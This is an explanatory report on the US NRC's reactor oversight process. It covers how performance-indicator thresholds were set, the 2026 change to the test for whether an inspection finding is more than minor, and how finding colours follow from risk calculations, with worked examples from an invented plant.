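For most indicators, the Green/White threshold is based on what was unusual in the industry in the 1990s. The Nuclear Energy Institute gave the NRC staff histograms of the highest value each plant had recorded, and the staff picked a round number that left about 95% of plants in Green. They rejected a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean because a few very bad plants would have made it more lenient. For power changes and functional failures, they used the mean plus one standard deviation, with data from July 1995 to June 1997.

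The staff then checked the threshold against a sample of PRA models and found that a plant operating at it would add less than 10⁻⁵ a year to its core damage frequency. An inspection finding becomes White at an estimated increase of 10⁻⁶ a year. The principle that a White indicator and a White finding mean the same thing therefore holds only loosely, because a White indicator can represent almost no added risk.

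The White/Yellow and Yellow/Red thresholds for scrams come from the risk calculations described in the first section. Yellow starts at the scram rate that adds 10⁻⁵ a year to core damage frequency, and Red at the rate that adds 10⁻⁴. The analysts used seven simplified NRC models, six licensee models, and results from twelve more licensee models that the institute supplied. For some other indicators the method failed because large changes in the indicator hardly changed the calculated frequency, so the staff had to use license limits or expert judgment instead.

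The threshold for emergency drills shows how rough the substitute could be. The indicator measures how often the plant's staff classify an emergency correctly, notify the authorities and recommend protective actions in time. The NRC had inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 but no scores, so it assumed ten such decisions per exercise and counted each as a success unless an inspector had reported a problem. That gave 51 failures in 1,410 decisions, a success rate of 96%. The NRC staff took the square root of that percentage, 9.7 points, as the standard deviation, subtracted it from the success rate and rounded up to set the threshold at 90%. This method isn't rigorous, a possibility the staff acknowledged. The usual formula for a success rate, applied to the roughly 120 decisions the staff expected at a plant over two years, gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points if the decisions are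 independent. The White threshold is then nearly four standard deviations below the average, so a plant can stay Green with a success rate much lower than chance would explain.

### The scram rate worked through

The scram indicator is the number of unplanned scrams, automatic or manual, in the past four quarters, multiplied by 7,000 and divided by the critical hours in the same period. The staff chose 7,000 hours because it is about a year of operation at 80% capacity.

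For a reactor that ran for 8,000 hours, three scrams give 3 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 2.6, which is Green. A fourth gives 3.5, which is over the threshold of 3.0, and the indicator turns White. A seventh gives 6.1, which is Yellow. A reactor that ran for only 4,000 hours would turn White at its second scram, because the indicator measures scrams per 7,000 hours of operation. To turn Red, a reactor would have to scram about once every 12 days of operation, and neither the licensee nor the NRC is likely to let it restart that often.

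Some in the industry objected to counting manual scrams. They feared that an operator who knew a scram would count against the plant might hesitate to scram the reactor when safety required it. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months, found that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original.

The scram rate counts all scrams equally, so a second indicator counts only those in which something else went wrong, such as a loss of main feedwater or of power to emergency equipment. The NRC introduced it in July 2007. In tests on past data, where the records were complete enough to tell, it identified every scram that the agency had classed as an accident precursor or had sent a reactive inspection to examine.

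### The Mitigating System Performance Index

A pump can let a plant down by being out of service when needed or by failing when it starts. The index combines the two for each of five systems: emergency power, high-pressure injection, heat removal, residual heat removal and cooling water. In simplified form,

MSPI = Σ wᵢ × (uᵢ − bᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the share of time that a piece of equipment was unavailable, or its estimated chance of failing, over the past 12 quarters. The baseline bᵢ is the normal value for the industry. The weight wᵢ is the rise in core damage frequency for each unit increase in uᵢ, which the licensee takes from its PRA. The result is an estimated change in core damage frequency, so even the index's Green/White threshold is expressed in terms of risk.

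The weight in this example is 0.00009, the amount by which core damage frequency rose at the invented plant from the first section when one diesel was out of service all year. Suppose the diesel is normally out of service 1% of the time but was out for 2.5% of the past three years, about 16 extra days, and its failure record is average. The index is then 0.00009 × 0.015 = 1.35 × 10⁻⁶, just over the White line.

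Because the index is a sum, good results for one component can cancel out bad results for another, and a component with a small weight could fail repeatedly without changing the total much. The guideline therefore also limits the number of failures, and a plant that exceeds the limit gets a White whatever the sum. The index replaced a simpler measure of unavailability in April 2006. The old thresholds were the same percentages at every plant, although the same downtime could be far more dangerous at one than at another. A drawback of the index is that it depends on the quality of the licensee's own risk model. A 2016 question in NRC's *Archived FAQs*, a collection of past questions about reporting, concerns an error in the Cook plant's PRA that had affected the plant's index.

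### Why indicators rarely leave Green

The 86% fall in greater-than-Green indicators partly reflects a real improvement, since scrams, which are hard to hide or redefine, have also fallen. But the colors exaggerate the change because only unusually high counts cross the thresholds. If scrams occur at random and a typical reactor averages 0.8 a year, about nine reactors in a thousand will have four or more in a given year. If the average falls to 0.4, fewer than one in a thousand will. Halving the scram rate would thus cut White results by over 90%.

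The same arithmetic limits how much can be learned about one plant from a Green result. A reactor whose underlying scram rate doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 a year would still be Green about 99% of the time. The NRC also publishes the number of scrams, which is more informative than the color.

The NRC told its commissioners in February 2026 that every indicator worse than Green from 2015 to 2024 involved a plant transient, a disturbance of normal operation such as a scram or power change. Taken literally, this means that the indicators for barriers, emergency preparedness and radiation safety stayed Green at every plant for a decade. Plants may have been that good, but the NRC had already noted that they typically run so far below the license limits on their barriers that they would rarely cross even the White threshold. Indicators that are always Green in these areas can't distinguish an excellent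 plant from a mediocre one.

The NRC could recalculate the Green/White thresholds from recent data, which would again put about one plant in twenty outside them. Some plants would then get extra attention merely for being below average in a safer industry. Fixed thresholds avoid this and allow every plant to be rated Green. That was a reasonable choice in 2000, when some plants still fell outside the thresholds. For most indicators, no plant has done so in the past ten years, so the thresholds are now mainly useful for detecting a large decline. Detecting subtler changes is left to the inspectors, whose hours the NRC has just cut.

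### The risks of self-reporting

The licensee makes the first decision on whether an event counts, even though reporting a White result leads to more inspection. Falsifying the figures would be a serious offense, but the more ordinary risk is that the licensee interprets an ambiguous rule in its own favor. The guideline addresses this through a "frequently asked questions" process, in which the NRC and the industry settle disputed cases at public meetings and publish the answers.

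In one case from the NRC archive, a control rod dropped into the core of Salem Unit 2 during low-power tests after refueling in November 2003, and the operators tripped the reactor. The resident inspectors wanted to count the trip as a scram because the reactor had been critical or very close to it and the control room log recorded it as critical. The licensee replied that the reactor was already subcritical when the operators tripped it, and the guideline counts only scrams from a critical state. The answer went against the inspectors and appeared in April 2005, about 17 months after the event.

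The scram count can also omit a real fault. At Oconee Unit 3 on December 31, 2004, a software error raised the power unexpectedly, and after the operators cut the demand, the control system inserted the rods far enough to shut the reactor down. The shutdown was not a scram because the rods moved at normal speed. Plants that scrammed in the August 2003 blackout, however, had to count those scrams, although the fault was in the grid. Licensees of several plants, including Columbia and Grand Gulf, have asked for one-time exemptions for particular scrams.

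NEI (2024) counts over 50 questions resolved since 2013, or about five a year, which is few for an industry that reports 17 figures per reactor every quarter. NEI was still asking the NRC to clarify when a manual scram is part of a normal shutdown.

An indicator's design can also reward a licensee for improving its score. A plant with poor drill results can hold more drills so that its failures make up a smaller share of the total. The NRC staff considered capping the number of decisions that would count, but decided against it because they wanted plants to practice more. They worried that a plant might coach one team through rehearsals and use it every year, so they added the indicator for how many of the emergency staff take part. The industry resisted at first because no regulation requires such participation. The two indicators together are harder to manipulate than either one alone,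 though the licensee still grades the drills.

### From a separate check to a part of other inspections

Until 2026, inspectors checked samples of the reported data against plant records under a separate procedure, the NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2025). As part of its cuts to baseline inspections, the NRC moved that procedure's main elements into the problem-resolution procedure, the resident inspectors' daily review of plant status, and the emergency preparedness inspections. Licensees must still correct past data when they learn that it was wrong, whatever the reason.

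Inspectors had complained that the old procedure took more time than it was worth. According to the NRC, it had also produced very few violations or findings. Most of these concerned data checking and reporting, and very few changed an indicator's color enough to affect the agency's response. The small number of findings is decent evidence that licensees report honestly, although they knew someone would check. The change matters little for scrams, which the resident inspectors know about within hours. Errors in equipment downtime and drill scores are easier to miss, and the NRC now depends more on an inspector deciding to look for them.

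### A redesign abandoned and two indicators under attack

The staff had planned to address the indicators' weaknesses in 2025. *Summary of the Performance Indicator Public Workshop Held on June 5, 2025* (Geary, 2025) describes a meeting with industry executives and others about a "holistic review and revision" of the whole program, intended to produce a new set of indicators that covered each cornerstone more fully. After the industry objected, the staff dropped that plan and decided to review indicators case by case from January 2026.

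The industry has used that review to propose removing indicators. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026), writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, argued that the NRC should drop the indicator for scrams with complications because every such scram already counts in the scram rate and inspectors follow up every scram. Riti also argued that the threshold has no basis in risk and that the criteria fit some designs badly, including the newer AP1000 with its passive safety systems. Four of the eight reporting questions since 2022 concerned this indicator.

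The complaint that this indicator is ambiguous is fair, but the claim that it duplicates the scram rate is overstated. Two complicated scrams in a year turn the indicator White, but the same two scrams in 8,000 critical hours give a scram rate of only 1.75 per 7,000 hours, well inside Green. Without the indicator, the NRC would still inspect each event, but the two scrams together would no longer lead to a supplemental inspection unless inspectors also made a significant finding.

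According to the NRC, the institute submitted a second paper in 2026 recommending that the agency also eliminate the Mitigating System Performance Index. If the NRC agreed, the only remaining indicator for safety systems would be the count of functional failures, which can't be rated worse than White, and the scram rate would be the only indicator with any threshold calculated from risk.

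## Deciding whether a problem counts as a finding

Unlike an indicator, a problem that an inspector finds has no value to compare with a threshold, so inspectors must first decide whether it deserves a rating. This decision also affects what the public can read, because inspection reports describe findings and usually leave out minor problems. In 2026, the NRC made the criteria for a finding stricter despite a formal objection from within its staff.

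### From an issue of concern to a finding

Screening starts with an issue of concern, such as the shut valve that disabled feedwater pump B at the invented plant. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), inspectors first decide whether the issue came from a performance deficiency, which means that the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure.

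A standard can be one the licensee set for itself, for example in a plant procedure or by joining an industry initiative, so a finding does not have to involve a violation of NRC requirements. If no requirement or standard covers an issue, inspectors who consider it unsafe must take it to their managers, who can consider imposing a new requirement.

A failure that the licensee could not reasonably have prevented does not count as a finding. If a pump breaks because of a manufacturing flaw that normal checks would not reveal, there is no performance deficiency and the NRC assigns no color, however dangerous the failure was. The agency may still respond in other ways, such as changing its rules.

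Inspectors must name the failure that led directly to the problem. Suppose a worker tested pump B and skipped the step for reopening the valve. The deficiency is the skipped step, and the shut valve is its result. If the worker skipped the step because of weak supervision, the inspectors consider that later as an underlying cause.

The inspectors then decide whether the deficiency is more than minor. If it is, it becomes a finding, and they record how it was discovered. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) distinguishes among problems the licensee found through its own tests or questioning, problems NRC inspectors found, and "self-revealed" problems that became obvious through their effects, such as a scram or a burst pipe. If the licensee noticed a problem but misjudged it, and an inspector caught the misjudgment, the finding counts as identified by the NRC.

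Inspectors also look for the main cause of the deficiency and usually assign the finding to one cross-cutting area. If the worker was rushing, the area would be human performance. They assign an area only if the cause reflects how the plant performs now, which normally means the deficiency occurred within the past three years. Before the 2026 revisions, inspectors also chose a narrower "aspect" within the area.

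### When traditional enforcement applies

The color scale measures safety significance, so it is a poor way to judge some violations. A supervisor who forges a maintenance record may not have raised the risk of an accident if the equipment is sound. The NRC handles such cases through traditional enforcement. It assigns the violation a severity level from I (most serious) to IV and can impose a fine.

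Traditional enforcement covers willful violations, violations that impede the NRC's work, and violations with actual safety consequences. Inspectors look for signs of willfulness, the NRC's Office of Investigations gathers the facts, and the agency's lawyers decide whether the violation was willful. A licensee can impede the NRC's work by giving it inaccurate information, failing to report an event, or changing the plant without a required approval. Actual consequences include core damage and radiation exposures above the legal limits. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary for licensees by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the NRC added another example of actual consequences in 2026, in which a licensee's bad advice during a real emergency leads the authorities to take the wrong measures to protect the public.

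A violation can fall under traditional enforcement and also have an underlying performance deficiency. If the deficiency would be minor or Green, the NRC normally pursues only the traditional case. If it might be worse than Green, a panel of managers decides whether to pursue one or both.

### Non-cited violations and a case from Palisades

One example of a Green finding comes from the Palisades plant in Michigan, which its owner was preparing to restart. Three NRC radiation specialists inspected the plant between February 23 and March 20, 2026. They identified elevated airborne radioactivity during two jobs, one of them on a heat exchanger in the shutdown cooling system. According to *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (Ziolkowski, 2026), the licensee had failed to assess the internal dose of several people who had been in areas with such levels. Internal dose is the radiation a person receives from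 material that has entered the body, for example through breathing.

An NRC regulation requires this monitoring, so the licensee had failed to meet a requirement. The NRC rated the finding Green and assigned it to human performance. A second Green finding concerned the licensee's precautions for work with high levels of alpha contamination. It covered violations of five requirements, which the NRC grouped because they came from one failure to carry out the radiation protection program. The agency considered a reactive inspection but decided against it.

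The NRC treated the violations in both findings as non-cited, which means it issued no formal notice of violation. It can do this for a violation associated with a Green finding, or for a Severity Level IV violation, if the licensee meets certain conditions, mainly that it has entered the problem in its corrective action program. Both findings still appear in a public report, and the licensee had 30 days to contest them.

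### Closing a question without a ruling

Some issues stall early in the screening because it is unclear what the licensee was required to do. This may depend on the plant's licensing basis, the requirements, commitments and design documents that its license is based on. A working group formed in 2018 found that both NRC staff and licensees thought these disputes could take far more effort than their safety importance justified. In 2019 the NRC introduced a procedure called very low safety significance issue resolution, which lets it drop such an issue without deciding whether the licensee broke a rule.

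Inspectors may use the procedure only if the requirement is still unclear after they have considered the licensee's information, the issue could not be worse than Green or Severity Level IV, and settling it would take more effort than it is worth. They may not use it merely because the licensee disagrees with them. In 2025 the NRC extended the procedure to cases where it is unclear whether a regulation applies at all. After an inspection ends, managers review the open issues every week and consider whether to drop them. The NRC can reopen an issue if new information clarifies it.

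Leaving a question unresolved because it hardly affects risk saves effort, but the rule remains as unclear as before, so the same dispute can return at the next inspection or at another plant. This approach also requires the NRC to judge how serious an issue could be before it has established whether the licensee did anything wrong.

### The more-than-minor test before and after 2026

Until May 2026, inspectors asked three questions about a performance deficiency and treated it as more than minor if the answer to any of them was yes. Could it reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event? Could it lead to a more significant safety concern if left uncorrected? Did it relate to an attribute of a cornerstone, such as design control, and adversely affect the cornerstone's objective? An appendix gave examples of minor issues for comparison.

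The first two questions allowed inspectors to count what might have happened or might happen later. Under the test the Commission approved in March 2026, a deficiency is more than minor only if it had an actual impact. The NRC staff defined actual impact separately for each cornerstone.

| Cornerstone | More than minor | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | The deficiency disturbed the plant, for example by causing a scram or a significant transient | It could only have affected future reliability or stability |
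| Mitigating systems and barrier integrity | Equipment or a barrier was inoperable or unavailable, or an error in an analysis removed the basis for presuming that it would work | It reduced a margin without calling operability into question |
| Emergency preparedness | It weakened one of the most important emergency functions, such as notifying the authorities | It had a less significant effect |
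| Occupational and public radiation safety | It led to an uncontrolled exposure or release, exceeded a limit, created a realistic potential for overexposure, or defeated a protective barrier | It had a negligible effect on safety |
| Security | It impaired the plant's ability to respond to an attack or significantly compromised access control | It had a less significant effect |

"Actual impact" here means an effect on the plant's equipment or programs, whether or not anyone was harmed. The test is looser for radiation safety, where a realistic potential for overexposure is enough. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) lists a compromised ability to assess dose among the signs that a deficiency is more than minor, so the Palisades failure to assess internal dose would probably still be a finding. Under the same notice, however, that problem is no longer grounds for a color worse than Green.

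The NRC also moved the test for minor problems into the significance determination process. Inspectors now use the NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026) to choose the cornerstone that a deficiency affects and the appendix that applies. Under the earlier appendix for operating reactors (NRC, 2020), inspectors only separated Green findings from those that needed more evaluation, because they had already screened out minor problems. Under the revised appendices, such as the one for shutdown reactors, they sort deficiencies into minor, Green and those that need a detailed risk evaluation.

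### A disabled pump and a calculation error

In the shut-valve example from the invented plant, the skipped step is more than minor under both tests. It qualifies under the old test because it affected the availability of a safety system, and under the new one because pump B was inoperable.

Now suppose pump B works, but an inspector discovers an error in the calculation of how much water it delivers. The plant needs 400 gallons a minute. The licensee's calculation gave 480, but the engineer had underestimated the resistance of the piping, and the correct figure is 420. The margin is 5% instead of 20%, but the pump can still do its job.

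Under the old test, inspectors could reasonably have disagreed about this error. One might have argued that it could lead to something worse. If the licensee later modified the piping in a way that reduced the flow by another 40 gallons a minute, its engineers would expect 440 but get 380, which is too little. Another inspector might have answered that the pump had enough margin and nobody was planning a modification. Under the new test the error is minor, because it did not affect operability. If the corrected figure had been 390, the licensee could no longer have presumed that the pump was operable, and the error would have been more than minor.

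If the minor error violates a requirement, the licensee still has to correct it, which should prevent the later mistake with the piping. But the inspection report normally will not mention the error, and the NRC will not count it as a sign of how well the plant's engineers work.

### Subjectivity and regional differences

The NRC staff's main complaint about the old test was that it could give different results for similar problems. The number of Green findings had long differed among the agency's four regions, and the disparity peaked in 2013. GAO examined it that September in *Analysis of Regional Differences and Improved Access to Information Could Strengthen NRC Oversight*. The differences narrowed after the NRC's 2015 training. The staff argued in 2026 that the improvement might not last, because the agency had given the training only once and many inspectors had since been replaced.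 Inconsistent screening had also kept coming up as a concern in surveys and evaluations from 2015 to 2023.

The staff made the test more objective and also raised the threshold. The regional differences are a good argument for clearer criteria, but they give much less support to a higher threshold, because training had already narrowed them while the questions stayed broadly the same. The case for a higher threshold depends more on efficiency and on the staff's view that published findings should better reflect effects on public health and safety.

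To support their approach, the staff looked at how five other federal agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, treat very minor violations. These agencies appeared to reserve formal enforcement for serious, willful or repeated violations and to use warnings or other informal tools for the rest. The comparison is of limited help because the NRC already left most Green violations uncited, and the question in 2026 was mainly whether to record the smallest problems as findings.

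The new test will probably be easier to apply, but it still requires judgment. Much now depends on whether equipment was operable, and the licensee normally decides that first. In a borderline case, a licensee that concludes its pump was operable can also argue that the error was minor. Inspectors can challenge that conclusion, and the NRC kept its procedure for reviewing operability decisions, but a disagreement about whether an error matters could easily become one about operability.

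### What the NRC may lose

The new test gives the NRC less early warning from its findings. A calculation error that removes a margin is harmless when an inspector finds it, but several such errors could show that a plant's engineering is getting worse before any equipment fails. Under the old test, some of these errors would have become Green findings. The NRC can still escalate a minor violation if the licensee does not correct it, and resident inspectors still review trends in the licensee's records. These safeguards help with individual problems, but they leave the NRC more dependent on the licensee's records to see patterns.

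The staff expected the number of Green findings to fall and acknowledged that this could affect the assessment of cross-cutting issues, which depends on how many findings a plant has in each area. The effect may be modest, since a 2014 staff review concluded that cross-cutting issues did not predict declining performance. The staff also warned that outsiders who judge the NRC by its findings might lose confidence in its rigor, and that inspectors' work might seem less valued.

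At least one NRC employee filed a non-concurrence, a formal statement of disagreement with a document before the agency issues it. The objection concerned the more-than-minor test, according to the staff paper, but the NRC has withheld both the statement and the agency's reply. The objection probably came from Region III, which covers much of the Midwest, including Palisades. Region III's entry in the paper's sign-off table, dated October 7, 2025, reads "non-concur", while the other three regions are listed without an objection. If so, the author's office would have to apply the test, which makes the reasons for the objection worth knowing. Without them, readers cannot judge whether the staff answered it well.

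### The vote and the revised manual

In a memorandum of March 25, 2026, the Commission approved the new criteria without changes. In a late-February vote sheet, *SECY-26-0014*, Commissioner Weaver agreed that the test would reduce subjectivity and probably lead to fewer published Green findings. Weaver also wrote that it would not make oversight less effective, repeating the staff's conclusion almost word for word without adding further evidence. The Commission also ordered a broader review of how the oversight changes and other regulatory reforms work together, due within 24 months of the final rules that implement Executive Order 14300.

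The NRC has since issued the revised chapters. Most of them, including those for operating reactors, fire protection and shutdown, are in *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026), dated April 30. The main screening chapters took effect on May 18. *Change Notice 26-021* (2026), dated May 8, revised the cybersecurity process and the chapter on writing inspection reports, and *Change Notice 26-022* (2026), dated May 14, revised the emergency preparedness process. The *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) followed on July 9.

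The NRC added the radiation safety criteria last, for workers on August 3 and, in *Change Notice 26-036* (2026), for the public on August 7. It had removed the old questions from the screening chapter on May 18, so inspectors had no current written test for radiation problems for about eleven weeks, unless they received interim guidance. On September 1, the NRC deleted the old appendix of examples because inspectors no longer used it.

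## Determining how significant a finding is

For most equipment problems, a finding's color depends on how much the deficiency raised the calculated frequency of an accident. Risk models do not cover a mislaid security document or a late emergency notification, so the NRC grades those by written rules.

### The thresholds and where they come from

The boundaries below come from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026).

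| Color | ΔCDF per year | ΔLERF per year | What the NRC takes it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10⁻⁶ or less | 10⁻⁷ or less | The plant fully meets the cornerstone's objectives |
| White | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ | Acceptable performance, with a minimal loss of safety margin |
| Yellow | above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Still acceptable, but with a significant loss of safety margin |
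| Red | above 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁵ | Possibly an unacceptable loss of safety margin |

The LERF boundaries are ten times lower, so the color can depend on LERF when more than one in ten of the added core damage accidents would release radioactivity early. Suppose a deficiency adds 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency, which is Green by that measure. If the containment would fail early in a quarter of those accidents, the deficiency also adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year to LERF, and the finding is White. Analysts grade such cases with the NRC's *Containment Integrity Significance Determination Process* (2026).

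The numbers go back to the Safety Goal Policy Statement of 1986, which said that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% each to the risks of sudden accidental death and of death from cancer that an average person living nearby already faces. Testing a plant against these goals directly would require modeling the weather, the evacuation and the population as well as the reactor, so the NRC uses a CDF of 10⁻⁴ a year as a substitute for the cancer goal and a LERF of 10⁻⁵ a year for the goal on sudden deaths.

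Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies those figures to plant changes that licensees propose. It calls an increase in CDF of less than 10⁻⁶ very small, and the NRC will usually consider such a change whatever the plant's total risk. The NRC will consider an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ if the plant's total CDF is below 10⁻⁴, and it normally rejects anything larger. The threshold for a White finding is therefore the increase at which the NRC would start to consider the plant's total risk, and the threshold for a Yellow finding is the increase above which it would normally reject a change. A deficiency at the Red threshold adds 10⁻⁴ to CDF, which equals the NRC's benchmark for the whole plant.

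### From screening questions to a preliminary color

Inspectors start with screening questions. The NRC's *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (2021) lists separate sets for initiating events, mitigating systems, barrier integrity and external events. For a safety system, for example, inspectors ask whether the whole system lost its function, or whether one of its trains (parallel sets of equipment) was out for longer than the license allows. If none of the answers points to a larger problem, the finding is Green without any calculation. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), the questions should quickly remove findings that are almost certainly Green, and the staff must justify any higher color.

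NRC staff who disagree with the result of the questions must take the case to a review board, and the director of the NRC's reactor oversight division must approve any change.

An Inspection Finding Review Board usually meets when a finding does not screen as Green. A senior regional manager chairs it. The board also includes the lead inspector, the responsible branch chiefs, an enforcement specialist and a senior reactor analyst, the region's risk specialist. The members first agree on what the licensee did wrong, because this determines which equipment failures the analyst will count. For example, the analyst looks at one pump if a worker skipped a step on it, but has to consider both pumps if the written procedure was wrong for both.

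The senior reactor analyst then does a detailed risk evaluation. In the NRC's computer model of the plant, the analyst marks the affected equipment as failed, adjusts related probabilities and compares the result with the plant's normal risk. The NRC has found that even experienced inspectors need 18 to 24 months of training before they can do this independently, and that most analysts need several years to understand all the assumptions in the models. It warns that untrained users tend to treat the software as a "black box". The licensee can run its own PRA, and if the two results differ, the NRC expects its staff to understand why before choosing between them.

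The Significance and Enforcement Review Panel, made up of managers and specialists from the region and headquarters, decides the preliminary color. If the panel chooses Green, that decision is final. Otherwise the NRC proposes White, Yellow or Red, or "greater than Green" if it cannot yet choose among them.

A letter from the NRC to one licensee shows that a finding can be significant even if it caused no harm. The plant had lost the system that cools the reactor during a shutdown, and the operators restored it well before the water could boil. The NRC agreed that the event had no actual safety consequence but still proposed a color above Green, because the loss came early in the outage, when no automatic system could inject water and the containment was not functional.

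### The licensee's reply and the final decision

The licensee can accept the preliminary color, reply in writing or argue its case at a public meeting called a Regulatory Conference. If it replies or attends a conference, the NRC reviews the new information before issuing the final color in a letter, and can lower a preliminary White, Yellow or Red to Green. A licensee that still disagrees can appeal if it meets conditions set out in a separate procedure.

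The NRC aims to issue the final letter within 255 days (about eight and a half months) of identifying the issue. It measures its performance against that target but accepts that complex or very serious findings may take longer. The target does not include time for an appeal, which comes after the final letter.

In 2018, the NRC tried to shorten the process by cutting the number of internal peer reviews to one, folding the final panel meeting into the review that follows the conference, and telling the panel to concentrate on significance and enforcement. The review boards, which also date from 2018, let managers settle the nature of the deficiency early so that the panel does not have to reopen it months later.

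### One pump out for 3, 30 and 40 days

In this example, which uses invented figures, a shut valve again disables pump B at the plant with two emergency feedwater pumps, but this time pump A stays in service throughout.

Suppose the plant needs emergency feedwater 0.6 times a year, each pump fails in 2% of cases, and the crew's last way to cool the fuel fails in 1%. With both pumps available, these failures together contribute 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the core damage frequency. With pump B out of service, the contribution is 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The increase also rounds to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

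As with the faulty diesel in the first section, the analyst multiplies the increase by the share of the year for which the pump was out:

ΔCDF = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ × days out ÷ 365

| Time out of service | ΔCDF | Color |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Green |
| 30 days | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| 40 days | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |

Each result is also almost exactly the added chance of a core damage accident during those days. The pump finding would become Red after about 304 days.

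### The inputs that licensees dispute

The first input open to dispute is the exposure time, which is how long the equipment could not do the job the PRA assumes it does. The NRC includes repair time if the equipment was unusable during the repair. The exposure time can differ from how long the pump was officially inoperable, because a pump that doesn't meet a license requirement may still work in most of the accidents the PRA covers.

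Often nobody knows when a fault began. Suppose pump B passed a test, failed the next one 50 days later and took two days to repair. If the pump wore out gradually, it could have failed on any day between the tests, so NRC analysts conventionally count half the interval. The exposure time is 25 + 2 = 27 days, and the finding is White at 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. If a worker instead left the valve shut after the first test, the pump was unavailable for the whole interval, so the exposure time is 52 days and the finding is Yellow at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The investigation into the cause can therefore change the color even if everyone agrees on the risk model.

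Analysts must also consider common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several pieces of equipment. If a worker skipped a step on pump B, the same worker may have skipped it on pump A. If this possibility raises the chance that pump A fails from 2% to 6%, the risk triples. The licensee may answer that pump A was tested and worked. The test is good evidence against a fault that was already present, but weaker evidence against one that takes time to develop, such as contamination in a shared oil supply.

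Credit for operator recovery lowers the estimated risk. If the operators would notice a shut valve and open it in time in 90% of cases, only a tenth of the added risk remains. An analyst has to judge how soon the operators would recognize the problem, whether they have a procedure for it and whether they could reach the valve during an accident.

| Assumption | 3 days | 30 days | 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
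| Original example | Green, 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | White, 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | Yellow, 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pump A three times as likely to fail | White, 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Yellow, 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow, 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crew opens the valve in 90% of cases | Green, 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | Green, 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | White, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The same 30-day outage can be Green, White or Yellow. If the crew would succeed 80% of the time instead of 90%, the 30-day result doubles to 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ and goes from Green back to White. Few plants have much data on how often operators under pressure find a particular shut valve, so a licensee and the NRC can each defend a different success rate.

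These inputs are harder to establish than the rest of the model because they depend on the facts of one event. Both sides can use industry records to estimate the frequency of a grid failure or the reliability of a typical pump. They have much less evidence about how long a particular pump was broken or whether its sister pump shared the defect, and each answer directly multiplies the result.

### Findings without a risk calculation

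A faulty warning siren matters only after an accident has begun, when people nearby need to know what to do, so it does not make core damage more likely. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) describes the emergency preparedness cornerstone as the last line of defense. Every finding in this cornerstone would score zero if graded by ΔCDF, so the NRC instead considers how important the affected emergency function is and whether the licensee lost that function or only weakened it. Excessive radiation doses to workers and small releases during normal operation do not affect core damage frequency either.

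When the staff cannot calculate the risk of a finding, the NRC uses deterministic thresholds, which are rule-based cut-offs that the staff have to place by judgment. For a calculated finding, the NRC derives the color from the risk and then looks up the response in the Action Matrix. With deterministic thresholds, the staff work in the other direction, asking how strongly the agency ought to respond to a particular failure and giving it the color that leads to that response. For example, a failure that deserves an extra inspection into its causes should be White. This approach follows from the principle that results of the same color should lead to the same level of NRC involvement, and from the NRC's view that findings are graded to decide what the staff should do about them.

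The rule is sensible because the staff know from experience which problems justify another inspection, and they have no experience measuring the core damage risk of a lost document. But it makes the thresholds hard to test. Unlike a calculated color, a deterministic one has no model behind it that could be wrong, so it can only be stricter or more lenient than someone else would have chosen. When the NRC relaxes such a threshold, the number of serious findings falls without any change at the plants. The staff acknowledged that this explained part of the decline in security findings.

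Under the security process of July 2026, for example, the NRC rates a finding about missing nuclear material Green if the licensee finds the material in an approved storage place within seven days, White if it turns up later or somewhere else, and Yellow if further searching is unlikely to recover it. A finding that involves less than a gram of material other than fuel is always Green. The staff took the one-gram limit from an existing reporting rule. They chose seven days because longer searches have typically lasted months and pointed to several faults in a licensee's accounting, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026).

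For sensitive security papers, the time limits depend on where someone left them. A paper left inside the protected area, the guarded zone around the reactor, is always a Green finding because everyone with unescorted access there has passed a background check. Elsewhere on the site, in a place without controlled access, a paper left on a desk becomes a White finding after one hour, and one left in a drawer after 96 hours. In a locked area with a known group of users and a record of entries, those limits are 14 and 30 days. The NRC does not consider whether an unauthorized person read the paper, because the licensee may have no control over that. The staff give good reasons for treating an exposed paper more severely than a hidden one, but they do not derive the limits from data on how quickly such papers are found.

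The cornerstones also differ in how they treat a problem that meets several criteria. For releases affecting the public, the NRC works through every applicable branch of its flowchart and uses the highest color. In parts of the security process, it takes an average.

### A new scale for security findings

In *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (SECY-25-0087, October 2025), King (2025), then the NRC's acting executive director for operations, asked the Commission to approve the main changes to security grading. King explained that the agency had no way to calculate ΔCDF for security. Its staff cannot say how often attacks will occur or how often guards will fail, and assuming that an attack is certain greatly overstates the risk.

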